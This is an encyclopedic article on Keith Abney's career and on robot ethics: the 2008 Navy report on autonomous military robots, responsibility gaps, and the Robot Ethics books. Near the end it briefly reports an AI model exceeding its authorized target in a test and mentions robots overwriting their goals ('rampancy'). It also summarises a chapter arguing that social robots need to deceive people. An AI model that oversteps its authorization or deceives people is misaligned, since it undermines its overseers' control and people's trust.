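# Keith Abney: career and work in robot ethics

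## Who is Keith Abney, and what is his place at Cal Poly?

Keith Abney is a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, San Luis Obispo (Cal Poly), who writes on the ethics of new technology, especially robot ethics, the study of moral questions about building and using robots. He wrote *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008) with the philosopher Patrick Lin and the engineer George Bekey. They examined the moral and practical risks of robots that fight without a human operator for the US Office of Naval Research, and described their study as "one of the first dedicated investigations" of the subject. The three then edited the collection *Robot Ethics* (2012). Lin, Abney and the philosopher Ryan Jenkins edited its successor, *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017).

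Abney has also written alone on several subjects, including robots in space. But his best-known works are co-written, and readers can seldom tell who wrote a given passage.

### Training and teaching

Cal Poly's *Keith Abney* page lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy from Emory University, a master's in theology from Fuller Theological Seminary in California, and two master's degrees from the University of Notre Dame, one in philosophy and one in the history and philosophy of science. The page marks the Notre Dame philosophy degree "A.B.D.", for "all but dissertation", an American term for someone who has finished the coursework and examinations for a doctorate but not the thesis. The cover of the Navy report accordingly has "M.A." after Abney's name and "Ph.D." after Lin's and Bekey's.

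The same page lists standard philosophy courses: Ethics, Business Ethics, Philosophy of Science, Philosophy of Biology, and Logic and Argumentative Writing. The religious studies program's *Keith Abney* page adds Critical Thinking and Philosophical Classics. Abney's stated interests are philosophy of science, science and religion, applied ethics, and axiology (the study of value), with no mention of robots. His biography from Oxford University Press, which published *Robot Ethics 2.0*, is closer to the subject of the books. It lists research on autonomous weapons, human enhancement, the bioethics of space travel, the patenting of living things, and how to tell science from non-science.

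The California Faculty Association, the union for California State University faculty, gave Abney its Outstanding Lecturer Award in 2002 and its Distinguished Lecturer Award in 2010. The first award came six years before the Navy report, so his teaching career was well under way before he published on robots.

Sources differ slightly on Abney's rank. In fall 2026, Cal Poly's philosophy department lists Abney under "Lecturers" in the university's *Faculty & Staff* directory, apart from the tenured and tenure-track professors. Oxford University Press uses "senior lecturer", as does *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (Lin, Abney and colleagues, 2024), a report on hacking in space. Tanner writes "senior philosophy lecturer" in *Sleepwalking Into Our Future*, an article for Cal Poly's magazine. The two titles most likely describe the same job, a teaching post outside the tenure track.

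Abney also works outside Cal Poly. In *AI/Robots and Ethics*, a talk at Allan Hancock College in California, Abney (2025) mentioned being on the bioethics committee at Arroyo Grande Community Hospital and being involved in "NASA Astrobiology & Society" and other space groups.

### The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group

Abney's research is based in the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which is part of the philosophy department. The group says it was founded in 2007 and describes itself as a non-partisan think tank on the risks, ethics and social effects of new technologies, "especially in security and defense applications". Its members write reports, develop courses, give public lectures and advise policymakers and businesses. They use "frontier ethics" to mean work on places that technology is opening up, such as the Arctic and outer space.

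The group grew out of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In 2007 The Nanoethics Group announced a conference talk by Lin, its director and a visiting assistant professor at Cal Poly. *Small frontiers carry big possibilities*, an article in the local weekly New Times, described Lin as trying to establish a center for ethics and developing technologies at the university. The group's name then changed twice in a short time. Lin and colleagues used "Ethics & Emerging Technologies Group" on an early version of the Navy report. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2009), a post on the blog Moral Machines, still used that name on February 1, 2009, and said the group was formerly the Nanoethics Group. One day later the group issued a press release, *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), under its present name.

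Sources differ on whether Abney was a founder of the group. Tanner calls only Lin a founder. *Early Detection Systems for Technology Ethics*, a 2021 magazine article from Cal Poly's College of Liberal Arts, places both Lin and Abney at the start. In *Cal Poly professors lay the groundwork for emerging technology and sciences*, an article in the student newspaper, Mustang News, Abney recalls that the group first worked on nanotechnology, and that Lin joined forces with him and Bekey after the Iraq War stirred interest in military robots. His account gives him the smaller part, which is some reason to believe it. By either the magazine's account or his own, Abney was there for the group's first work on robots.

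Outside sponsors pay for much of what the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group publishes. The US National Science Foundation funded five of the eleven reports featured on the group's home page in late 2026, and the Office of Naval Research, the Greenwall Foundation and a center for AI safety at Northwestern University funded one each. The grants are not large. Cal Poly's *Ryan Jenkins* page records $240,336 from the National Science Foundation for a study of predictive policing between 2019 and 2022, with Jenkins as principal investigator and the University of Florida as partner. Cal Poly's *Faculty and Staff Awards 2015* lists $54,000 from the same foundation for Lin's work on ethical rules for cyberwarfare.

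The group's military funding is relevant because it writes about military ethics. Jenkins told Mustang News that the members were "like Switzerland, completely neutral". Lin, Bekey and Abney were more exact about their own position in 2008, saying they wanted to help guide research on military robots responsibly, not encumber it. That stance is moderate but not quite neutral, since some critics of such weapons would prefer that the research stop.

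By 2021 the college counted six to eight core researchers in the group and called it the largest cluster of technology ethicists in North America. In 2026 the team has 23 members, nine of them external fellows at other institutions. Lin is director and Jenkins is associate director. Abney is the only senior fellow, a title Jenkins previously held. Like Abney, four of the eleven ordinary fellows are on the department's list of lecturers.

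Abney is named on two of the group's recent projects. Tanner lists him with Lin and Jenkins on the predictive policing study, which examined software designed to forecast crime. He is also second of six authors on the 2024 report on space cyberattacks, and in the 2025 talk he still acknowledged the National Science Foundation grant behind that work. The group has also run workshops on AI kitchens and robot cooks, at the Vatican in 2025 and in Singapore in 2026. Jenkins lists AI kitchens among his grants. Abney's biography in the space report mentions funded reports on military robots, military human enhancement, AI ethics and cyberattacks, but does not mention cooking.

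### The three collaborators

Patrick Lin brought the group a specialty in technology ethics and an organization for pursuing it. According to Cal Poly's *Patrick Lin* page, he studied at Berkeley and earned his doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara. He was already working on human enhancement, the subject of the 2007 conference talk, before the Navy report. Lin also represents the group elsewhere more often than any other member. He attended the United Nations meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva in April 2015, is affiliated with Stanford Law School, and sits on an advisory group to the US National Space Council.

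George Bekey contributed the engineering expertise, and his reputation was much older than the field of robot ethics. In a memorial tribute for the National Academy of Engineering, Ballon and Yortsos write that Bekey joined the University of Southern California (USC) in 1962, helped create a four-legged walking machine called the "Phony Pony" in 1966, and co-developed a five-fingered robotic hand that could shake hands in 1977. He founded USC's robotics laboratory and was founding editor of two robotics journals. According to USC's *George Bekey* page, he taught part-time in Cal Poly's biomedical engineering program after 40 years as a full-time professor at USC. This put him on the same campus as Lin and Abney. The Navy report used his textbook *Autonomous Robots* (2005) as the starting point for its definitions of a robot and of autonomy. Bekey died on October 17, 2024, aged 96.

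Ryan Jenkins arrived in 2015, after the Navy report and the first collection. He has a doctorate from the University of Colorado Boulder and works mainly on military ethics and normative ethics, the study of what makes actions right or wrong. He is especially interested in consequentialism, the family of theories in which actions are judged by their results. Before joining Cal Poly's group, he wrote about whether Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, was a physical attack. In 2015 he published a paper with Duncan Purves and Bradley Strawser on whether autonomous machines can act for the right reasons. Jenkins is now a full professor, and Cal Poly gave him its Distinguished Scholarship Award in 2025.

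Abney's main joint works with these three are:

- 2008: *Autonomous Military Robotics: Risk, Ethics, and Design*, with Lin and Bekey.
- 2011: "Robot ethics: Mapping the issues for a mechanized world", with Lin and Bekey, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.
- 2012: *Robot Ethics*, edited with Lin and Bekey (MIT Press).
- 2013: *Enhanced Warfighters: Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, with Lin and the law professor Maxwell Mehlman.
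- 2017: *Robot Ethics 2.0*, edited with Lin and Jenkins (Oxford University Press).
- 2021: "Big Brother Goes to School", with Jenkins and Zach Rentz, on campus surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- 2024: *Outer Space Cyberattacks*, with Lin, Jenkins and three others.

Publication years sometimes differ between catalogs. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists the first *Robot Ethics* under 2011. *Autonomous Military Robotics*, the Navy report, has been widely read for a document of its kind, with 24,336 downloads from Cal Poly's online repository.

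### Some terms

The Navy report is the best source for definitions of a few ideas that recur throughout this work. Lin and colleagues define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, where "thinks" means that it makes at least some decisions without an outside controller. The Air Force's Predator drone qualifies because it handled some of its own navigation, even though people flew it remotely and made the decisions to strike. A remote-controlled toy car does not qualify, and neither does a laptop, which cannot move objects in the physical world.

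Robot ethics covers how people should design and use robots, and whether robots themselves could ever behave morally. Lin, Bekey and Abney thought it was becoming a field in its own right. Computer ethics rarely dealt with war, or military ethics with machines that make choices. Robots that care for the elderly or replace surgeons fall outside military ethics altogether.

A moral agent is a being that can make moral judgments, act on them and be held responsible for what it does. A normal adult is a moral agent, but a landslide that kills people is not. Whether a robot could be one is among the central disputes in robot ethics. The answer matters because if a robot cannot be blamed for a wrongful killing, either a human must take the blame or nobody does.

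"Autonomy" causes more confusion than any other word in robot ethics. Engineers use it to mean a machine's capacity to operate in the real world for extended periods without external control, once someone has switched it on. Lin, Bekey and Abney stipulated that programming and design do not count as external control, so a machine that follows a programmer's instructions can still be autonomous, even if its behavior is fully predictable. They also rejected a purely technical measure of autonomy, the time a system can run before it has to check back with a human. By that measure a landmine is infinitely autonomous, which they found incoherent because a landmine does not think.

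Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant use "autonomy" in a much more demanding sense, to mean the freedom to choose one's own ends and not only the means to ends that others have set. A bomb-disposal robot that plans its own route across a field is autonomous in the engineer's sense but not in Kant's, because it cannot choose a different goal. Military planners use the engineer's sense when they speak of autonomous weapons, so the label does not imply anything about moral freedom or responsibility.

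Just war theory is a set of principles on when going to war is justified and how a war may be fought. Its modern form owes much to Thomas Aquinas and the natural law tradition, and it has shaped the international laws of war. Theorists divide it into three stages. *Jus ad bellum* concerns the decision to go to war, which requires, among other things, a proper authority, a just cause such as self-defense, and the failure of peaceful means. *Jus in bello* concerns conduct during the fighting. Soldiers must use no more force than the military goal requires (proportionality), and they must distinguish combatants from civilians and never intentionally kill civilians (discrimination). *Jus post bellum* covers what happens after the war, including occupation and the release of prisoners.

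Most theorists treat these judgments as independent. A soldier who took part in the My Lai massacre committed a war crime whether or not the United States was right to fight in Vietnam. Lin, Bekey and Abney focused mostly on *jus in bello*, because they thought robots were very unlikely to start wars any time soon but might well have to tell a combatant from a civilian.

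## What did the 2008 Navy report say about robots that fight?

The final version of Lin and colleagues' study for the Navy is dated December 20, 2008. By then, news organizations reported that the military was using more than 5,000 robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. Congress wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The Defense Department's 2007 plan for the next 25 years of unmanned systems never used the word "ethics", and Lin and colleagues aimed to address that omission.

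According to the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, the project had three consultants: Colin Allen of Indiana University, Peter Asaro of Rutgers and Wendell Wallach of Yale. The discussion of how to program ethics draws on Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2008), and Asaro contributed to the discussion of legal responsibility. The ideas in those parts therefore come from more people than the three named authors, and it would be wrong to credit them to Abney alone.

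Lin and colleagues took their standard for military robots from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. A robot has to behave better than human soldiers do, above all by committing fewer war crimes, but it does not have to make the right choice every time. Lin and colleagues thought this a low standard, given how often soldiers break the rules, and they thought a robot might meet it because it does not panic or avenge dead friends. It also has no survival instinct, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot.

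### Why rules, calculation and learning each fall short

Some robots do such narrow jobs that their designers can foresee every situation and program the right response to each. Lin and colleagues call these robots "operationally moral" because the designers do all the moral reasoning in advance. A robot that works in places its designers never imagined must be able to weigh moral considerations itself, which they call "functional morality". Most of their discussion of programming is about how an engineer might build this ability.

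The report finds problems with the most obvious way to make a robot act ethically, which is to give it fixed rules. It objects that Kant's rules, to act only on principles that you could will everyone to follow and never to treat people merely as means, are hard to apply to particular cases and take no account of results. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics look easier to program. A robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with that law, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either. But the First Law would forbid an armed robot to attack people, which is its purpose. The laws could also fail to prevent harm. A criminal could divide a bombing among several robots, so that one places the dynamite, another attaches the cord and a third lights it, and none of them knows that it is helping to kill anyone. A robot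 might also mistake a surgeon's use of a knife for an attack on the patient.

A second method, utilitarianism, is to have the robot calculate consequences and choose whatever does the most good. But nobody can forecast all the effects of an action, and the programmer would have to decide whose welfare counts and how far ahead to look. The robot might still be calculating when the time to act has passed. Even a perfect calculation could recommend something terrible, such as executing an innocent person to prevent a deadly riot.

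Engineers could instead let the robot learn right and wrong by trial and error, as a child does. Lin and colleagues judged the learning techniques of 2008 too crude for this. That objection is now dated, but their other doubts remain more relevant. Learning works best when the system has one clear goal, which is rare in war. A robot in a situation unlike its training has no rule to fall back on. It is also hard to determine why a trained network made a particular choice.

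The report therefore favors a hybrid, in which the robot starts with some fixed rules and learns the rest. This approach is modeled on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that focuses on the character a person should have rather than the rules they should follow. People acquire virtues through practice, and many virtues depend on a person's role. Good eyesight, for example, is a virtue in a rifleman. A virtuous war robot would be fierce toward enemies, helpful to allies and reliable at telling them apart.

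This describes the robot that Abney and his co-authors want more than it explains how to build one, as they admit. For the foreseeable future, they would settle for a robot with a "virtuous partial character" and keep it out of situations that such a character cannot handle.

### The laws of war as a stand-in

In the meantime, Lin and colleagues propose programming the robot with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when force is allowed on a given mission. Governments have already written these down. Using them avoids the dispute over which moral theory is correct. It also settles whose morality the robot should follow, since an American robot would follow the American military's code.

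Under the doctrine of double effect, the laws of war can permit an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians. The attacker must not intend their deaths or use them as a means to victory, and the military goal must be important enough to justify them. The political philosopher Michael Walzer adds that soldiers must also try to reduce the danger to civilians, even at some risk to themselves. Human soldiers find this hard, and Arkin thought it would be easier for robots. Lin and colleagues go further, arguing that once a robot can tell soldiers from civilians at least as well as a human operator can, the laws of war may permit or even require its use.

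Robots would have trouble following the laws of war for two reasons. First, the rules are vague. Commanders must keep civilian deaths in proportion to the military gain, but the law doesn't say whether they may kill five civilians to reach one high-ranking enemy, and a robot may need an exact number. Second, robots may misidentify what they see. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, imagined a child pointing an ice cream cone at a patrol robot that takes it for a gun. *Autonomous Military Robotics* considers letting robots fire only at weapons, or only in zones that civilians have fled, and recommends long testing before any robot meets civilians.

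The report rejects fixed rules because they fail in unforeseen situations, yet its stand-in relies on fixed rules for war, where such situations are common. The report defends this arrangement as temporary and says early robots will do narrow jobs. That defense is reasonable for a robot hunting submarines, but much less so for one patrolling a city.

### Would robots make war too easy to start?

Asaro, a consultant on the project, had argued in 2007 that robots would tempt leaders into war because fewer soldiers would die and governments would therefore lose less support.

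Lin and colleagues answer that robots do not change whether a war is just, since the war must still be a proportionate last resort in a just cause. This is true, but it does not address Asaro's worry, which is about what leaders will do, whatever just war theory permits.

The report's better reply is that the same objection would apply to body armor, long-range missiles and battlefield medicine, which also make war less dangerous for the side that has them. This shows that saving soldiers' lives cannot be enough to condemn a weapon. The effect could still be harmful, since removing nearly all of one side's soldiers from danger could tempt leaders to go to war far more than better armor does. The report also suggests that an overwhelming robot force might deter anyone from fighting, though it concedes that such a force might only start an arms race.

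In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that armies may use killer robots under certain conditions. They call the worry that such robots make war easier a serious one, but do not answer it.

### Who answers for a robot's war crime?

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow raised the objection that has mattered most to philosophers. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. It does so deliberately, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the machine does it.

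Simpson and Müller summarize his answer as a trilemma. The programmers are not responsible, because they built a machine that learns and acts in ways they cannot predict. The commander is not responsible either, any more than an officer is for a subordinate who disobeys orders. That leaves the machine, but punishing a machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that a wrong has occurred and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

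Sparrow argues that such a gap makes the weapon immoral, because respect for an enemy requires that someone answer for the decision to kill him. The enemy's family also deserves to know who decided and why. The gap matters in practice too, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify who is responsible, and armies will then have less reason for restraint.

Lin and colleagues knew Sparrow's argument well and thank him in their preface for discussing the work with them. Their solution is to build every military robot with what they call a "slave morality". The phrase has nothing to do with Nietzsche's use of it. It means that the robot may choose how to reach its goals but can never change the goals themselves. The argument runs as follows:

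1. To be morally responsible, a being must have autonomy in Kant's sense.
2. A robot with a slave morality lacks it, because other people have set its ends.
3. The robot is therefore a tool, and blaming it makes no sense.
4. Both ethics and military law hold people responsible for the tools they choose.
5. The commander chose to deploy this tool, so the commander answers for what it does.

They make an exception for faults the commander did not know about. If someone deliberately misprogrammed the robot, or the factory built it badly, responsibility falls on the programmer or the manufacturer.

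The report also considers the Nazi soldiers' excuse that they were only following orders. The excuse failed for them because a human being can disobey, even when the consequences are terrible. According to the report, a properly programmed robot "literally could not disobey orders intentionally". The report argues that machine learning doesn't change this, because the robot may learn better ways to reach its goals, but the part of its program that contains the laws of war and the rules of engagement stays locked. If that lock fails, the robot overwrites its own basic goals. The report calls this "rampancy" and says engineers should do whatever is necessary to prevent it.

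A ground robot guarding a road might shoot an enemy soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. A commander who sent the robot out knowing that it often failed to recognize surrender is plainly to blame, as is a manufacturer that hid a defect in the robot's camera. But the same thing could happen when everyone has done their job, if the robot learned in training that a sudden upward movement of the arms often comes before a grenade, and no test revealed the habit. By the report's reasoning, shooting him was a badly chosen means to a goal that never changed, so the commander is still responsible for the death.

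The example is plausible. In *Twenty seconds to comply*, Sparrow (2015) describes recognizing surrender as a profound problem that few people have studied. A white flag is fairly easy to detect. But as Sparrow (2016) points out in *Robots and respect*, an unconscious soldier, whom the law also protects, can look to a computer much like one lying in ambush.

### Does the answer work?

It counters part of Sparrow's argument. Sparrow contrasts an autonomous agent with one whose actions serve the ends of others. By his definition, a robot with a slave morality is not fully autonomous, and someone else can be responsible for it. But he also expects advanced machines to fall in a "grey area" between simple devices and full moral agents. A robot that learns its own way of fighting could fall there even if its final goals never change. The robot's lack of Kantian autonomy explains why nobody should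 blame it, but a further argument is needed to show that blaming the commander is fair.

The answer also fits badly with the report's earlier discussion of programming. There, Lin and colleagues present slave morality as an apparently conclusive reason to reject rule-based ethics for military robots. They say that if a robot merely serves its commander's goals, then from a rule-based point of view there is no robot ethics, only the ethics of the people who command robots. In their reply to Sparrow, they accept almost exactly that conclusion when they treat the robot as a tool and hold the commander responsible.

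One passage is about which theory should guide the robot's conduct and the other is about whom to blame, so they don't flatly contradict each other. But the report treats shifting all moral questions onto the commander as a defect in one passage and a solution in the other, and it needed to explain the difference. Its "virtuous" robot also has virtue only in a much weaker sense, like a rifleman's good eyesight, because nobody can praise or blame the robot for its character.

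Their treatment of orders has a similar problem. When discussing the laws of war, they count it as an advantage that a well-programmed robot would refuse an unlawful order. But they also say, in reply to Sparrow, that the robot could not intentionally disobey. The natural way to reconcile these claims is to rank the laws of war above any order. But then a robot might refuse to attack a house because it detects children inside, while its commander believes that the attack is lawful. They raise this case and ask who would be responsible for what happens next. They leave the question open, although the argument from slave morality was supposed to have settled it.

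The report's argument depends on engineers being able to fix a robot's goals in advance, and recent AI models give some reason to doubt that they can. In an OpenAI test with difficult or impossible tasks, the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model, running without production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did, but a clean result on one test falls short of the guarantee the argument requires.

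Even if the goals hold, it may be unfair to hold a commander responsible for learned behavior that nobody foresaw. People are responsible for their tools partly because they know roughly what the tools will do. The officer in the grenade example knows only that the robot passed its tests. It is fair to ask the officer to justify deploying it, but if that decision was sensible on the evidence, blaming the officer for this particular death seems like punishing bad luck.

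Lin and colleagues partly concede this near the end of their study, where they say that making the commander ultimately responsible "may oversimplify matters", because a procurement officer or manufacturer may have let a design problem through. They also discuss a more promising approach from liability law, in which a court can find one party 10% responsible for a harm and another 90%. That would suit most robot accidents better than a rule that starts with the commander, but it would not help where every party took proper care.

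For such cases, Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do. This is fairer than blaming an officer who never agreed to be responsible. It guarantees that someone will answer for the death, but it doesn't settle whether that person deserves punishment.

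### Later arguments for and against such weapons

Simpson and Müller give up the assumption that every wrongful death needs someone to blame. They compare robots with bridges. Engineers build a bridge to a required level of reliability, and if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault. For robots, governments would set the required reliability, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the permitted uses. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame. But if the standard allowed for, say, one civilian killed for every 100 enemy fighters, some deaths would be nobody's fault.

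Their two conditions are that robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. They also reject the comparison between robots and irresponsible teenagers that makes Sparrow's grey area persuasive. They argue that someone who deploys a nearly autonomous robot is responsible for the killings that follow, just as an adult who arms a child soldier is, however close the child is to maturity. Their policy is "Regulate; don't ban."

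Simpson and Müller's view handles the grenade example better than the 2008 answer does. Lin and colleagues would hold the commander responsible in any case, whereas Simpson and Müller would first ask whether anyone had failed in a duty. Their argument depends on robots making war safer for civilians, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about whether robots would do so.

By 2016 Sparrow had partly changed his own view. He accepted that robots might reliably identify military targets under water, in the air or in other places with few civilians. He also conceded that his argument about responsibility probably requires a stronger kind of autonomy than many planned weapons would have. Some of them may have no agency and simply carry out the intentions of whoever launches them. The Navy study had made a similar claim about tools.

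But he did not accept its standard. If soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten enemy fighters, that does not excuse a soldier who negligently kills two. Sparrow argues that "better than humans" is good enough only if the total number of civilian deaths is all that matters. Simpson and Müller offer a way around this objection, because under their conditions each civilian faces less danger than before. They compare this to a dam that might burst but still leaves the villagers below it safer than they were with natural floods.

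Sparrow's main objection in 2016 is about respect. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that even in war people must treat their enemies as fellow human beings. Most people feel that sending a machine to kill someone treats the victim like vermin, and he thinks this feeling is enough to justify a treaty banning such weapons. Calling the robot a tool does not answer him, because he now objects to the commander's choice of that tool.

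The objection is weak in that it relies on current attitudes. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply in the same journal, rejects as illusory the line Sparrow draws between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. Simpson and Müller expect the revulsion to fade as robots become familiar, as it has with artillery. Sparrow doubts that it will, but he admits in a note that his argument will eventually lapse if armies adopt these weapons and the public gets used to them.

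## What did his books and chapters add to robot ethics?

Lin, Bekey and Abney's 2011 survey in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* covered robots in civilian life as well as in war. Lin (2011), in *Robot Ethics: A Crash Course*, lists the survey's three broad categories of problems as safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact. By then, Lin, Bekey and Abney were already editing a book in which other people would discuss many of these problems in more detail.

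### The first collection

*Robot Ethics* (2012) has 22 chapters and 386 pages. In its preface, which Lin reprinted in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*, the editors explain that anyone interested in the subject had to piece the discussion together from books, journals, news articles and websites. They wanted to collect expert opinion in one book that students, policymakers and people in industry could follow without much background in robotics or ethics.

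Each editor wrote one of the three introductory chapters. The later chapters cover programming, war, law, sex, medical care and robot rights. The book's contributors include philosophers, engineers, computer scientists and lawyers. In the part on programming, James Hughes takes a Buddhist approach to robot ethics, while Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor base theirs on divine commands. Ryan Calo writes about privacy, and Kevin Warwick about robots with biological brains.

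Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach used their chapter to answer critics of *Moral Machines*, the book that informed much of the Navy report's discussion of programming. They still held that machines with more freedom need more moral standards. But they accepted the criticism that they may have encouraged the illusion of a technological fix for the dangers of AI. They wished they had thought more about the settings in which robots work, and about people's responsibility for designing those settings. A review of *Robot Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews called their replies "refreshingly honest and constructive". The criticism applies less to the Navy report, because it also considered limiting where robots could fire.

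Other reviewers liked the book's range. The blog post *Allenby reviews Robot Ethics in Nature* (2012) quotes Allenby, a professor of engineering and law at Arizona State University, who valued the variety because different uses of robots raise different ethical issues. A military robot has to obey the laws of war, whereas a robot carer has to deal with patients who may trust it or even grow fond of it. Another reviewer called *Robot Ethics* "thorough, thoughtful, and stimulating" and noticed that some contributors thought a fully autonomous robot unlikely, though almost all of them discussed the possibility.

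### Abney's own chapters

Abney's solo chapter is "Robotics, Ethical Theory, and Metaethics: A Guide for the Perplexed". Metaethics is the study of what morality is, including whether moral claims can be true, rather than which actions are right. The preface describes the chapter as an overview of ethical theories and issues relevant to robotics, not as a new theory. An engineer with no background in ethical theory would need such an overview before reading the chapters on programming.

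Allenby concluded from the book that society must work out its responses to new technologies as they arrive, and not simply react with the ethical frameworks it already has. This chapter is in some tension with that lesson because it is a guide to those existing frameworks. But it is hard to see how anyone could improve on them without first knowing what they are, so it makes sense to put the chapter at the front of the book.

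Abney wrote the book's closing chapter, "Roboethics: The Applied Ethics for a New Science", with Gianmarco Veruggio, the Italian roboticist who introduced the word "roboethics". The chapter is more definite about robots themselves, and its abstract separates three meanings of "robot ethics". A hospital robot that lifts patients can illustrate all three.

In the first meaning, robot ethics is a branch of applied ethics, like bioethics, and concerns what robots do to society. Veruggio and Abney include protecting human dignity and the rights of the weakest people. They also want to limit a "robotics divide", in which robots worsen existing inequalities or create new ones. Here the questions about the lifting robot would be whether it degrades patients and whether only rich hospitals can afford it.

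The second meaning is the moral code that programmers put into the robot, which is not aware that it has one. If the code forbids lifting a patient who refuses and the robot lifts one anyway, people can judge that it acted immorally, whether the cause was a mechanical fault, a software bug or a designer's lack of foresight.

In the third meaning, the robot does its own ethical reasoning. It understands its choices and responsibilities from a first-person perspective and freely chooses what to do. Only a robot like this would be a full moral agent. It would be personally responsible for its actions, and its programmers, designers and builders would not.

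This division resolves one of the difficulties in the Navy report, which ruled out robot ethics for a robot with a slave morality yet discussed at length how to program one ethically. Such a robot has a moral code in the second sense but no morality of its own in the third. The division does not settle whether it is fair to blame the commander.

The chapter is joint work, and it is uncertain how much of this is Abney's. The abstract describes the second kind of robot as "just following orders" and contrasts it with one that does not "slavishly" obey. Both phrases resemble wording in the Navy report, which Veruggio did not write, so Abney may have drafted those passages.

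Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, had already divided robot ethics into three parts: the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. The first two overlap heavily with two of Veruggio and Abney's categories. Veruggio and Abney's remaining category differs from Asaro's because it describes what it would take for a robot to answer for its own conduct, not how people should treat robots.

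Asaro also differs from Veruggio and Abney on moral agency. He proposed a continuum from amoral machines to fully autonomous moral agents, along which robots might move as they gain abilities. Veruggio and Abney's third meaning requires self-conscious choice, which looks more like a threshold. A continuum better suits machines that improve a little each year, but a threshold is more useful to a court, which must eventually decide whether a defendant is answerable.

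Abney returned to the Navy report's subject, military robots, as sole author of *Autonomous Robots and the Future of Just War Theory* (2013), a 14-page chapter in a Routledge handbook on the ethics of war. The publisher's record includes no abstract, and the title gives no evidence that he had changed his mind about responsibility or anything else in the report.

### What changed by 2017

*Robot Ethics 2.0* has 24 chapters and uses self-driving cars as a case study throughout. Anđelić (2017), who reviewed it for the journal Prolegomena, reports the editors' reasons for a second book. A campaign against killer robots had begun in 2013, and one against sex robots in 2015. The Dallas police had used a robot as a mobile bomb to kill a suspect. The editors also wanted a more diverse group of researchers than in the first book, from 2012.

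The second collection includes new authors, and only four people have chapters in both books: Abney, Bekey, Jason Borenstein and Steve Petersen. Veruggio, Asaro, Sparrow, Allen and Wallach wrote for the first but not the second.

The chapters on cars extend the discussion of the responsibility gap from military robots to cars. Wulf Loh and Janina Sombetzki argue that drivers or users remain responsible for the outcome when a car faces an ethical dilemma. Jeffrey Gurney would hold the technology's developers as responsible as a driver when the car causes harm. Jason Millar accepts that cars will make some decisions themselves but wants users to guide the important ones. His proposal would strengthen the case for blaming users, because someone who chooses in advance how a car should behave in a crash has made part of the decision. It would do little to settle who is responsible for an accident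 that nobody foresaw.

Because people disagree about which moral theory is true, Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim offer a method for choosing between theories rather than defending one. The Navy report dealt with the same disagreement by falling back on the laws of war. Car makers have traffic law, but it was written for human drivers and gives little help in choosing whom to hit.

War takes up less of the second book, where it shares a part with sex and love. Leonard Kahn discusses whether military robots make armed conflict more likely, a worry Asaro had raised and the Navy report had only partly answered. Other chapters move further from the first book's topics. Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell argue that social robots need to be able to deceive people, and that deception is sometimes morally necessary. Abney's own chapter is about robots in space.

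Anđelić welcomed the book as an excellent starting point but pointed out that the 2012 collection had already covered most of its topics. He mistakenly lists robots for medicine and care among the new issues, though the first book had a whole part on them. Self-driving cars are a better example, since they take up most of the second book's opening part and no chapter title in the first book mentions them.

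Another favorable review, *Robot Ethics 2.0* in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes the authors as "concerned but not alarmist". It highlights the chapter by Shannon Vallor and Bekey on deep learning, which uses many-layered networks and underlies much recent AI. People may be unable to tell why such a system made a decision. The reviewers add that a very intelligent machine could still make mistakes that a child ought to spot, and that people might not be able to tell a mistake from something they had failed to understand. The Navy report raised the same concern about trained networks, but it is more serious here because a machine that usually outperforms people is harder to overrule.

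### Can a robot be a moral agent?

The sharpest contrast with Abney's view comes from "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing", a chapter by Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves in the 2017 book that Abney helped edit. Their argument concerns deontology, the family of moral theories in which some duties and prohibitions hold even when breaking them would do more good.

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves begin with phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience such as pain, according to the abstract on PhilPeople. They argue that if robots have none, there is good reason to think robots lack the mental capacities needed for agency. Deontological requirements apply only to moral agents, so they do not apply to robots. They conclude that robots should be consequentialists, acting for the best results, "even if consequentialism is false".

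Suppose a rescue robot in a flooding mine can close a hatch, which will drown one miner and save five, and that morality forbids a person to kill the one. On this argument, the prohibition does not apply to the robot because it is not a moral agent, and the robot should close the hatch. But the engineer who built the robot to do this is a moral agent. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves accept this point and say that their argument does not necessarily make it permissible to create such robots.

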